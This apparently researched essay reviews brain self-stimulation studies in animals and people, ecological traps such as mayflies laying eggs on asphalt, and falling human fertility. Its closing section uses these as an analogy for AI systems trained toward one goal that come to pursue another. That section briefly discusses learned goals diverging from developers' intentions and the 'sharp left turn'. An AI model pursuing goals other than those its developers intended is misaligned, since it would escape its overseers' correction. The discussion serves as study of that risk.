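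In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) put each rat in a box with a lever that delivered brief electrical stimulation to its brain and nothing else. They later switched the current off to see whether the rat would stop pressing. One of the most effective sites was the septal area, near the midline towards the front of the brain. Rats with electrodes there spent 75% to 92% of their time pressing while the current was on and 6% to 21% after it went off, according to SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the effect was comparable to that of natural rewards. Bursten and Delgado (1958) extended the work to monkeys in *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey*.

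How fast a rat pressed depended heavily on where its electrode was. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, gives these rates:

| Site of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Midbrain, near the interpeduncular nucleus | up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Preoptic area, in front of the hypothalamus | about 3,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
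| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |
| No current, after the first hour | about 5 or fewer |

The area where stimulation is rewarding is also large. In an early sample of 76 electrodes, rats stimulated themselves at 36 sites, avoided stimulation at 11, and showed no clear preference at the other 29.

These results contradicted the leading theory of reward at the time, which held that a reward is a reduction in a drive such as hunger. (Metoyer's artificial agents received their extra reward on the same principle.) The theory implied that strong input to the brain is punishing and only its decline is rewarding, but Olds's rats worked hard to get more input.

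Olds considered whether a rat in a small box might press the pedal out of a kind of compulsion, without seeking the stimulation. To check, he made rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. On the first day, their first run took more than 100 seconds on average. On the next three days, it took about 50, 30 and 12 seconds. Each of these runs came before the day's first stimulation, so the rats must have remembered overnight that the pedal was worth reaching.

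### Stimulation against pain, food and sleep

To compare stimulation with food, Olds built a box with a lever at each end and an electrified grid in between. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross the grid to get three more at the other. Olds increased the shock until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats endured much stronger shocks for stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal. Olds judged that in some cases the drive for stimulation was at least twice as strong as the hunger. But a rat can easily survive a day without food, so this doesn't show that a starving rat would choose stimulation.

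Olds also let rats press the lever for as long as they liked. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. At some other sites, rats can get enough of the stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down much sooner, and one of them pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had the lever for an hour or the whole day.

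The popular story that rats will press a lever for brain stimulation until they starve is true under a particular schedule. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave rats access to food for only a short period each day and made stimulation available during the same period. Some rats spent this time on stimulation and neglected food to the point of starvation.

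Rats behave differently when they can get both food and stimulation all day. In *Continuous Opportunity for Reinforcing Brain Stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) found that such rats kept stimulating themselves day after day but still ate, slept and maintained their weight. A rat with constant access to food can press the lever until it gets hungry, eat, and go back to pressing. On Routtenberg and Lindy's schedule, a rat that postpones its meal may miss it, and it gets hungriest after the food is gone.

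A short daily feeding period can be dangerous even without an electrode. In *Self-Starvation of Rats Living in Activity Wheels*, Routtenberg and Kuznesof (1967) gave rats an hour a day to eat and a running wheel for the rest of the time. These rats ran more and more, ate too little, and starved. The starvation in the earlier experiment was therefore partly due to the feeding schedule, not just the stimulation.

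### Urges that depend on hunger and hormones

Even when an animal passes up food, its hunger can still affect how much it wants the stimulation. At a current of 10 microamperes, one of Olds's rats pressed three times as often when hungry as when full, although the difference disappeared at higher currents. A castrated rat with an electrode in another part of the brain pressed at 15 microamperes when it had plenty of the male hormone testosterone, but not even at 55 when it had little. Across 16 rats, the sites where hunger increased pressing tended to be those where the hormone reduced it. Olds inferred that the brain has partly separate reward systems for food and sex.

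Stimulation at some of these sites also made rats eat. In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every animal that ate in response to stimulation also stimulated itself at a high rate. If the current simply made rats hungry, they should have avoided it.

Berridge and Valenstein (1991), in *What Psychological Process Mediates Feeding Evoked by Electrical Stimulation of the Lateral Hypothalamus?*, tested whether the current makes food taste better to rats. Stimulated rats ate more but didn't lick their lips more at a sweet taste. In Berridge's terms, the current had increased "wanting" without increasing "liking".

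### Light that activates only dopamine neurons

An electrode excites many kinds of cell at once, and Olds estimated that its effect reached at least half a millimetre from the tip. With optogenetics, researchers can activate only dopamine neurons.

Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, gave mice a lever that used light to stimulate dopamine neurons in one part of the midbrain. The mice learned to press it without any natural reward. They did not slow down the way mice working for food do as they fill up. They also adjusted their pressing when the number of presses needed for each stimulation changed, which suggests they were trying to keep up a certain rate of stimulation.

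In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014) stimulated dopamine neurons in a neighbouring region. Their mice also learned quickly, but soon pressed the lever less when it stopped working. Quick learning therefore doesn't mean that a habit will persist without the reward.

But the habit can return much later. Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, let mice stimulate the same region up to 80 times a day for 12 days. When the mice returned to the box a month later, they pressed the lever eagerly, although it now switched on only the small lamp that had accompanied the laser.

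Cocaine partly replaced the stimulation. Trained mice normally took about 85 stimulations in 45 minutes, but after the highest dose of cocaine they took about 30. Pascoli and colleagues conclude that the laser stimulation and cocaine act through some of the same circuits.

### Mice that keep pressing despite punishment

Then, on four days, Pascoli and colleagues gave the mice a mild half-second shock to the feet with every third stimulation, after a warning signal. They counted a mouse as persisting if it gave up less than 20% of its usual stimulations and as stopping if it gave up more than 80%. They ran similar tests on mice that pressed for cocaine or sugar water.

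| Reward | Mice | Persisted | Stopped | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on dopamine neurons | 34 | 23 (68%) | 10 (29%) | 1 |
| Cocaine | 22 | 5 (23%) | 16 (73%) | 1 |
| Sugar water | 13 | 0 | 11 (85%) | 2 |

The sugar result partly reflects the design, because the researchers chose a shock strong enough to stop mice from pressing for sugar. These mice also had unlimited ordinary food, and hungry mice working for their only meal might well have put up with the shock. The comparison with cocaine is more informative and suggests that direct stimulation is even harder to give up than the drug. But the laser also acts faster than cocaine, so the difference may come from its speed as well as its selective effect on dopamine neurons.

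The mice that stopped were no more sensitive to pain than those that persisted in a separate test with hot water. They had also worked about as hard for stimulation when the number of presses required for each stimulation kept rising. The main difference was that, by the end of training, the mice that later persisted pressed more often during the five seconds between a successful press and the laser, when pressing had no effect.

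In a later experiment, 60% of mice persisted and 40% stopped, according to the University of Geneva press release *Drugs of abuse* (2018). Pascoli (2018), in *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction*, traced the difference to a connection from the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps animals weigh up outcomes, to the dorsal striatum, which helps select actions. The connection was stronger in the mice that persisted. Strengthening it artificially in mice that had stopped made them press compulsively, and weakening it in persisting mice had the opposite effect. This is good evidence of a cause, because the behaviour changed in both directions.

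The 2015 study had already tested the cortex at one end of this connection. With a drug that reduced its activity, only 5 of 16 mice persisted despite the shocks, compared with 14 of the same 16 when they were tested again without the drug. Because all of them had the drug in the first test, growing used to the shocks might explain some of the increase. But 5 of 16 is also well below the 23 of 34 that persisted in their first test without the drug.

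Nobody yet knows why the connection strengthens in some mice and not others. Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018) reports that the mice were genetically identical and mentions a suggestion that different experiences had changed how their genes worked. The split seems reliable. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* reports the same two groups, and Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, again found that only a fraction of mice persisted with cocaine.

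These mice may represent only one way of becoming addicted. Lüscher notes in *The transition to compulsion in addiction* that the cortex gains influence over behaviour in the laser experiments, while other studies of addiction in animals and people point to strong habits and a loss of control by the cortex. The sessions with punishment also lasted at most an hour, so they don't show whether a mouse would neglect food or sleep for the laser.

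### Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in patients' brains in 1950. He let some patients stimulate their own brains, and unlike rats, they could describe what it felt like.

*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (Heath, 1963) describes two such patients. A man with narcolepsy preferred the button that stimulated his septal area. He said it felt "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm. He explained that he sometimes pressed it frantically to try to reach orgasm, but he never did, and at times the pressing left him with a "nervous feeling". The other man, who had epilepsy, most often stimulated a site in the thalamus that made him irritable. He said that he could almost recall a memory during the stimulation, and kept pressing to bring it into focus.

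The best-known patient is B-19, a 24-year-old man described in Moan and Heath's (1972) *Septal Stimulation for the Initiation of Heterosexual Behavior in a Homosexual Male*. He stimulated himself up to 1,500 times in a session and reported "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth". When the researchers took the device away, he protested, "pleading to self-stimulate just a few more times".

This experiment was meant to make a gay man heterosexual, and the researchers arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute while they recorded his brain activity. Heath also implanted electrodes in many patients with schizophrenia, whose ability to consent was doubtful. Baumeister (2000) concluded in *The Tulane Electrical Brain Stimulation Program* that the experiments were dubious even by the standards of their time.

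The evidence is also weaker because the patients depended on Heath for treatment and may have told him what they thought he hoped to hear, and because he decided which of their remarks to publish.

### A patient with a stimulator at home

Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues (1986), in *Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation*, describe a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She could adjust the current at home. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, though no orgasm, and she began to use it all day. She neglected her family and hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial.

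She reported that the erotic feelings often came with "an undercurrent of anxiety", and she became extremely thirsty. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

Berridge argues that each pulse from many of these electrodes made the patient want something, often sex or simply another pulse, without providing much enjoyment. This would explain why Heath's patient with epilepsy kept choosing a site that irritated him, and why the woman asked for help stopping. It also fits the behavior of the rats that ate more without seeming to like the food more.

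B-19 is a harder case for Berridge, because B-19 did report pleasure and Heath described him as euphoric. Berridge replies that B-19's published remarks contain no clear statement that the electrode itself felt wonderful, and that sexual arousal can be exciting without being satisfying. This is plausible, but there is too little of B-19's own testimony to settle the matter. The woman may have started pressing mainly for relief from pain, which is neither an urge for sex nor a pleasure in the usual sense. A better test would be to switch an electrode on and off at random without telling the patient, and to ask for separate ratings of how good they feel and how much they want more.

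The woman's case shows that people can use a stimulator compulsively, but not how often they do. Surgeons have since implanted stimulators in more than 100,000 people, mainly for movement disorders, and reports of compulsive use are rare. But most of those electrodes are in other parts of the brain, and doctors usually limit how far patients can change the current, so the rarity of these reports doesn't show that most people would resist a lever like Olds's.

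### Compulsions under dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and patients take drugs to make up for the loss. The main one, levodopa, turns into dopamine in the brain. Others, called dopamine agonists, act directly on dopamine receptors. An agonist stimulates these receptors for hours whether or not anything good has happened, so in many patients the signal depends less on the events that usually cause it.

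Weintraub and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, interviewed 3,090 patients at clinics in the United States and Canada. They found that 13.6% had at least one of four problems: compulsive buying (5.7%), gambling (5.0%), binge eating (4.3%) and compulsive sexual behaviour (3.5%). The share was 17.1% among patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9% among the rest.

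A survey at one point in time can't show whether the drug or the compulsion came first. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age and other factors, which matters because doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who are more prone to these problems. The disease itself is an unlikely explanation, because people who take agonists for restless legs, a condition that doesn't destroy dopamine neurons, can develop the same compulsions.

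Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal Analysis of Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, followed 411 French patients for several years. Among patients without an impulse control disorder at the start, they estimated that about 52% of those who ever took a dopamine agonist would develop one within five years, compared with 12% of those who never did. Few patients had never taken an agonist, so the second figure is uncertain and could plausibly be between 5% and 30%. The disorders became more common with higher doses and longer use, and gradually went away when patients stopped taking the drug. This is stronger evidence that agonists cause them, although patients were not randomly assigned to take the drugs or to stop.

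The French figure is much higher partly because it counts everyone who develops a problem over five years. The American survey missed patients whose problems had already ended, perhaps after their doctors lowered the dose.

One possible mechanism, based on the theory of prediction errors, is that a drug that keeps the receptors active all the time may weaken the effect of the pause in dopamine after a disappointment. Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly (2004), in *By Carrot or by Stick*, found that Parkinson's patients on medication learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones, and that patients off medication showed the reverse. A gambler who learns from wins but not from losses will keep betting. The drugs could also directly strengthen the pull of a casino or a shop window, as Berridge's account suggests, and the surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

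Most of these patients take the dose their doctor prescribed and pursue gambling or food rather than the drug, so they are not wireheading in the strict sense. But about 3% to 4% of patients at specialist clinics have dopamine dysregulation syndrome, which means they take far more medication than they need to control their movement symptoms and find it very hard to cut down.

Levodopa misuse may be uncommon partly because pills act slowly. Rats press a lever less for brain stimulation when it is delayed by even a second, and a levodopa tablet usually takes half an hour or more to work. The risk of involuntary movements from taking too much may also deter patients, as may having to explain why a prescription ran out early. To test whether speed matters, researchers could randomly assign patients to fast-acting injections or slow-release patches of similar total strength and compare how often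 they misuse them.

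## Evolved drives that no longer track fitness

A drive can also go wrong in a brain that works normally, without an electrode stimulating its reward circuits. An animal choosing where to live can't count the offspring it will raise there, so it relies on cues such as how dense the shrubs are or how green the leaves are. If the surroundings change, it may keep following a cue that no longer helps it.

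### How to recognise a trap

Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, use the term *ecological trap* for cases where an animal chooses a poor habitat because of a cue that used to indicate a good one. The wider term *evolutionary trap* covers any decision that goes wrong in this way, including the choice of a mate or food. A population caught in a trap can go extinct if its numbers fall too low before it adapts.

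*A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) describes how an ecological trap can arise. Suppose a bird settles where the leaves are greenest, because green leaves usually mean plenty of insects later in the season. If foresters spray part of the wood with insecticide, the insects disappear but the leaves stay green, so the bird is as likely to settle there as anywhere else. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten, the bird will prefer the sprayed part. A trap can also arise when a habitat becomes more attractive but its quality stays the same.

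To prove that a trap exists, researchers have to show that animals prefer the worse option, or like it at least as much as a better one, and that the animals that choose it survive or reproduce less. Counting the animals in each place doesn't establish a preference, because dominant animals may have driven weaker ones out of the places they all like best. Researchers can measure preference better by recording where migrating birds settle first, or by offering animals a choice in an experiment.

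Robertson and Hutto applied these criteria to 45 papers that claimed to have found a trap or that others had cited as evidence of one. Only eight had a reasonable measure of preference, and five met all the criteria. In one of the eight, goldeneye ducks preferred nest sites near the shore and the forest edge, but nesting there did them no detectable harm. Five other papers used artificial nests, which can show how often predators raid a site but not whether a bird would have chosen it.

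One of the five successful studies was an experiment with indigo buntings, small songbirds that like forest edges. Researchers cut clearings in a forest, some with long, winding edges. Older males, which can usually claim the territories they want, favoured the clearings with more edge and were more likely to return to them the next year. But birds in those clearings raised fewer young, probably because nest predators also like edges.

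Robertson and Hutto conclude that ecological traps are rare, hard to detect, or both. Many of the 45 studies had some other purpose, so their failure to meet the criteria is weak evidence of how common traps are.

### Mayflies that lay eggs on a road

Mayflies normally lay their eggs on water. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics watched them lay eggs on a dry road near a mountain creek outside Budapest (*Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs En Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, 1998). All the eggs laid on the road die, and a single female's packet contains 6,000 to 9,000 of them.

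Light reflected off smooth water is horizontally polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly from side to side. Many water insects use this to find water. To test whether mayflies do too, Kriska and colleagues laid sheets of different materials on a road and counted the insects that landed on a 10-centimetre square in 30 seconds. At the height of one evening's swarm, 166 mayflies landed on shiny black plastic and none on white plastic or aluminium foil.

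| Surface | Degree of polarisation | Response of the mayflies |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 55% | Landed in large numbers |
| Dry asphalt | 31% | Swarmed and laid eggs, mostly on smooth, dark patches |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 15% | A few landed |
| Matt black cloth | 9% | Hardly any landed |
| Shiny white plastic | 8% | Hardly any landed |
| Aluminium foil | 3% | Hardly any landed |

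The mayflies ignored the matt black cloth, which was about as dark as the plastic, so darkness alone didn't attract them. They also ignored the black plastic when Kriska and colleagues held it upright, which would have made the reflected light vibrate vertically.

Robertson and Hutto count this as strong evidence of a trap. The loss is clear, since no egg laid on the road survives. The preference is less certain, because the experiments compared materials on the road with one another and never with the creek. Kriska and colleagues infer that the road can be more attractive than the creek because ripples and light from below the surface weaken the creek's polarisation. The road also has open sky above it, which mayflies need for mating, and its warmth prolongs the swarm by about 15 minutes. But the mayflies gathered over both the road and the open stretches of the creek, so they may like the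 two equally, which would still make the road a trap. There is better evidence of a preference in dragonflies, which choose pools of crude oil over water when both are available and die in the oil.

### Beetles on bottles and turtles near lamps

Crew reports in *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* that males of one Australian jewel beetle species fly a metre or two above the ground, looking for the large, flightless females. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes males trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, and suggests that the colour of the glass and the light reflecting off its small bumps attracted the beetles.

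KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) describes the small experiment that followed. Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed them. Another male clung to his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

This case meets neither criterion. Nobody gave the males a choice between a bottle and a female, so they may have mounted the bottles only because no female was in sight. Nobody measured how many matings they missed, either. A male that won't let go of a bottle very probably loses some chances to breed, but the effect on the population could be tiny if few males come across bottles.

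Newly hatched sea turtles emerge at night and crawl towards the brighter horizon, which on a dark beach is over the sea. *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, by McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026), covers a stretch of the Florida coast with many artificial lights. Hatchlings emerged from 1,048 nests in six years, and at 36% of these nests at least five hatchlings went the wrong way. At the affected nests, an average of 54% did so. Judging by their tracks, 39% of the disoriented hatchlings still reached the water, while 6% ended up on roads or in car parks. More nests were affected on nights with little moonlight, as expected if lamps compete with the natural glow over the sea.

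*Nest-to-Surf Mortality of Loggerhead Sea Turtle (Caretta caretta) Hatchlings* (2019) is a better source on survival. It draws on cameras and direct observation at five beaches on Florida's east coast, where 7.6% of 1,089 hatchlings failed to reach the sea. Crabs were the main cause at three beaches, but at Boca Raton, a city beach, the main cause was crawling in the wrong direction. Researchers there followed six hatchlings that had headed inland. Ants killed two, and the other four were stuck in vegetation until the researchers rescued them.

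The turtles arguably meet both criteria, although they are choosing a direction rather than a habitat. On a lit beach, hatchlings can head for the sea or the lamps, and those that head for the lamps are less likely to survive the night. But lamps can also hide the horizon, so some hatchlings may be lost rather than attracted to anything. The effect on the population is also unclear. *Impacts of artificial light at night in marine ecosystems* notes that long-term effects are hard to measure in animals that take decades to mature.

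### Exaggerated stimuli

Kriska and colleagues call the light from asphalt a "supernormal stimulus", an artificial cue that provokes a stronger response than the natural one. The idea comes from the biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. In 1950, Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Tinbergen also described oystercatchers that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than their own.

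In 1975, the psychologist John Staddon suggested why birds might evolve a preference for oversized eggs. If small eggs hatch less often than large ones, selection will favour birds that prefer larger eggs. No nest ever contained an egg the size of a football, so nothing selected against birds that would prefer one, and the preference evolved without an upper limit. This resembles the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which a proxy fails outside the range where it used to work.

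Animals can also learn exaggerated preferences. In a 1959 experiment by Harley Hanson, pigeons got food for pecking at a yellowish-green light but not at a slightly yellower one. When he later showed them many colours, they pecked most at a light greener than the rewarded one. So a strong response to an exaggerated cue doesn't prove that the preference is inborn.

Later work has made some of the classic examples less convincing. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size, and biologists used to attribute this to the chick's huge red mouth. In 1998, Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble showed that the mouth isn't enough. Warblers brought less food to a blackbird chick than to a cuckoo chick of about the same size, until the researchers played recordings of a cuckoo's begging calls beside the blackbird. A cuckoo chick calls so fast that it sounds like a whole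 brood of warblers, so the parents are responding fairly normally to what they hear.

Carel ten Cate reported in 2009 that in Tinbergen's first counts, gull chicks had pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. Tinbergen had adjusted the figures because the chicks had seen the red spot far more often and might have tired of it. When ten Cate and his colleagues repeated the experiment, their results supported the adjustment.

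Some animals prefer exaggerated stimuli to natural ones, but famous examples can't show how common this is. Calling a stimulus "supernormal" also requires comparing it directly with the natural object, and the beer bottles that male jewel beetles try to mate with have become a popular example without such a comparison.

### Why people eat more ultra-processed food

Writers often describe ice cream and crisps as exaggerated stimuli for people, which fits Yudkowsky's view that we overeat because modern food tastes so good. Feeding trials can partly test that view.

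In *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (2019), Kevin Hall and colleagues had 20 adults live in a hospital ward for four weeks. The participants ate ultra-processed food (industrial food such as packaged snacks and ready meals) for two weeks and minimally processed food for two weeks, in random order. The meals offered on both diets contained the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, and they gained 0.9 kilograms on that diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the other.

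The participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, so the results don't support the idea that people overeat ultra-processed food because it tastes better. They ate the ultra-processed food faster, and its solid portion had nearly twice as many calories per gram because the researchers had matched the fibre by dissolving a supplement in the drinks. Fullness may therefore be the proxy that fails, since someone who eats soft, concentrated food quickly can take in a lot of calories before starting to feel full.

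Two later trials fit this explanation. In a 2024 trial by Hamano and colleagues, nine overweight Japanese men ate about 810 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet and chewed less for each calorie. In 2025, Lasschuijt, Forde and colleagues compared two ultra-processed diets that differed in texture. People ate about 370 fewer calories a day on the diet whose texture made them eat more slowly.

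However, ultra-processed food doesn't always make people gain weight. In 2025, Dicken and colleagues gave 55 adults in England each kind of diet to eat at home for eight weeks. Both diets were designed to meet national guidelines on healthy eating. The participants lost about 1% of their body weight on the ultra-processed diet and 2% on the other.

By Robertson and Hutto's criteria, none of these trials shows that people are in an evolutionary trap. The participants couldn't choose between the diets, so the trials didn't measure preference, and gaining a kilogram is not a loss of fitness. The trials do show that the body's control of eating works worse with some modern foods.

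### Sex without children

The loss of fitness is much easier to see with contraception. In the early 1960s, women worldwide had about five children on average. They now have a little over two, and in South Korea the rate fell to 0.72 in 2023. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself in the long run if few people die young.

Contraception separates sex from reproduction, so people can satisfy an evolved drive without its usual result. Some of the best evidence that access to contraception affects fertility comes from Matlab in Bangladesh. From 1977, health workers in about half of the district's 141 villages visited women at home and offered them contraceptives. Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz (2007), in *Family Planning as an Investment in Development*, found that fertility in these villages was about 15% lower than in the others. The programme also included health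 care for mothers and children, which may have contributed to the difference.

But fertility fell considerably in the other villages too. In France it began to fall in the late eighteenth century, long before the pill or cheap condoms. Couples there must already have wanted fewer children and used cruder methods, such as withdrawal. So although contraception makes it easier to have a small family, something else must explain why people want one.

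### Whether small families pay off later

Small families may be good for fitness after all. In the 1940s, the ornithologist David Lack argued that birds lay the number of eggs that leaves the most *surviving* young, which may be fewer than they could lay. The same could be true of people if children from small families go on to have many more children themselves. Parents whose two children each have three children end up with six grandchildren, two more than parents whose four children each have one.

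Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this in *Low Fertility Increases Descendant Socioeconomic Position but Reduces Long-Term Fitness in a Modern Post-Industrial Society* (2012). They used records of 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. People with fewer children had descendants who were more successful socially and economically, for up to four generations. This advantage was greatest in families that were already well off.

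However, the descendants' success did not lead them to have more children. Having fewer children was a good predictor of having fewer descendants later. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues had found much the same in 1995 among more than 7,000 men in New Mexico, where those with the most children also had the most grandchildren.

These studies are observational, so they could miss a benefit of small families. Parents who want few children may pass on the same wish, which would reduce the number of grandchildren even if the extra attention had made the children better able to raise large families. The Swedish data also cover four generations of peace and rising wealth, so we can't tell from them whether a family's wealth would save its descendants in a famine. But nobody has found the benefit in a modern population, and it is hard to test the idea that it would appear only in a future famine.

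### Status, costs and imitation

If small families don't increase fitness, people may have them because they still pursue sex and status, which used to lead to children and no longer do. Daniel Pérusse tested this in *Cultural and Reproductive Success in Industrial Societies* (1993) by asking more than 400 men in Quebec about their sex lives. He used their answers to estimate how many conceptions they would have caused without contraception. Higher-status men had higher estimates but did not have more children. The theory predicts this result, but the estimates rely on men's own reports of how much sex they have, and high-status men might exaggerate more.

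Status is still linked to reproduction in some populations. Martin Kolk found in 2022 that, among Swedish men born between 1940 and 1970, those who earned more over their lives had more children. Among women, the relationship was negative in the older generations and became positive in the younger ones.

Another explanation is that small families are still partly an investment in children. Goodman and colleagues suggest that parents limit their families because it is expensive to raise a child who can compete for good schools and jobs. In the past, a child's social position could decide whether the child survived and married, so parents who cared about it would have had more descendants. The same concern now leads parents to spend more on fewer children. If this is right, a child's status is a substitute goal, and parents are pursuing it past the point where it increases their fitness.

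People also copy one another, and the successful people they copy often have small families, because those who spend years on education and a career tend to have fewer children. The habit of having few children can spread even though it lowers the fitness of everyone who adopts it, since people can learn it from teachers and colleagues as well as from their parents.

Evidence for this comes from Brazil, where the television network Globo expanded across the country over several decades. Most of the leading women in its soap operas had one child or none. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) found that women had fewer children in areas that received the channel, and that the effect was stronger among poorer women. Access to the channel didn't make contraceptives easier to get or schools more expensive. It may have lowered fertility in other ways, for example by making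 people want the expensive things they saw on television.

These explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for part of the decline. A drive for sex explains why people keep having sex when they don't want children, but not why they want so few. The cost of raising children is a better explanation for why parents stop at two than for why other people have none. Imitation can explain why family size changes so quickly, but not where the preference for small families started.

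### How far humans have departed from fitness

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, argues that humans remain fairly successful by evolution's measure. There are now more than eight billion people, up from about one billion in 1800, and most adults still have children. She therefore questions the story, often told as a warning about AI, that humans have abandoned what evolution selected them for.

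Population growth is only indirect evidence, because natural selection favours designs that reproduce more than others in the same population, not designs that make the species numerous. How far people have departed from fitness also depends on whom they are compared with. For most of history the population hardly grew, so the average woman must have had only about two children who survived to have children of their own. A woman today who has 1.6 children, nearly all of whom survive, isn't far below that average.

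People have far fewer children than they could. In the mid-twentieth century, married women among the Hutterites, a North American religious community that rejected birth control, had about ten children each, and many families in rich countries could afford to keep that many alive. One would expect this gap in organisms that don't have fitness as a goal.

Grace's argument also depends on how long low fertility lasts. At 1.6 children per woman, each generation is about three quarters the size of the one before, so after five generations about a quarter of the original number would be left. At South Korea's 2023 rate, 4% would be left after three generations.

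Selection could eventually reverse the decline. People who want many children, or who are careless with contraception, leave more descendants, and if genes influence these traits, the traits will become more common. Felix Tropf and colleagues (2015), in *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies*, estimated that common genetic differences account for about 10% of the variation in how many children women in Britain and the Netherlands have.

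A standard formula in genetics gives a rough idea of the speed. If women have $m$ children on average, with a variance of $\sigma^2$, and a share $h^2$ of that variance is due to inherited genes, then selection raises the average in one generation by about

$$\Delta m = h^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

The fraction $\sigma^2/m$ appears because large families contribute more people to the next generation than small ones. With $m = 1.6$, $\sigma^2 = 1.5$ and $h^2 = 0.1$, the average rises by about 0.09 children per generation. At this rate, the average would take about six generations, or 180 years, to get back to 2.1 if nothing else changed.

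Researchers have also detected such selection directly. In Iceland, Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) found that genetic variants associated with more education had become slightly rarer among people born between 1910 and 1990, because carriers tend to have fewer children and have them later. The change was only about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. Culture and living conditions can change fertility much faster. In South Korea, the average number of children per woman fell from about six in 1960 to about two in 1983, in less than a generation.

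## Whether the evolutionary case predicts what trained AI systems will pursue

Some AI researchers treat people's failure to maximize their reproductive fitness as a warning. They argue that since natural selection produced a species that uses contraception, developers who train an AI system to do what they want may get one that pursues something else. Others think the comparison is too weak to support any conclusions about AI.

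### The argument step by step

The fullest early statement is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares restated the argument in 2022, and the two of them gave it a chapter in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Natural selection favoured some of our ancestors' designs over others according to how much they increased inclusive fitness.
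2. This produced people who pursue food, sex, status and other things, and who go on pursuing them when they no longer increase fitness.
3. Developers also train AI systems by results. They adjust a system until its behaviour scores well, without choosing the goals behind that behaviour.
4. Training resembles natural selection in the respects that made people's goals differ from fitness.
5. So a trained system may pursue something other than what its developers trained it for.

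The third premise describes how developers train a neural network, which contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A procedure called gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's score, then adjusts them all slightly to improve it. Developers don't write a goal into the network, and they mostly can't identify one by inspecting the parameters afterwards.

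Soares also expects an AI system's abilities to spread rapidly to new fields at some point without its good behaviour spreading too, which he calls the "sharp left turn". Byrnes (2025) quotes this prediction at length in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Yudkowsky's explanation is that experience corrects false beliefs but not misplaced goals. For example, an engineer who is wrong about steel will eventually build a bridge that falls down, but caring about the wrong things need never stop him from building sound bridges.

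Beren Millidge argued the opposite in 2024, on the grounds that knowing what people want is usually easier than knowing how to bring it about. Someone with no idea how to make a plague can still oppose making one, so an AI system could learn preferences about things far beyond its abilities. Byrnes replies that this assumes the system already cares about those preferences in a way that will survive new ideas and options, which is what the two sides disagree about.

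How much the evolutionary case proves depends on how strong a conclusion is drawn from it. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) separates the claim that people regularly sacrifice fitness for other things, which he hopes is uncontroversial, from the claim that the future wouldn't be particularly good if an AI system valued goodness only in the way people value fitness. A single example is enough to show that selection by results can produce a mind with other goals, but not how often this happens or how far the goals will diverge.

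### Whether fitness was ever the target

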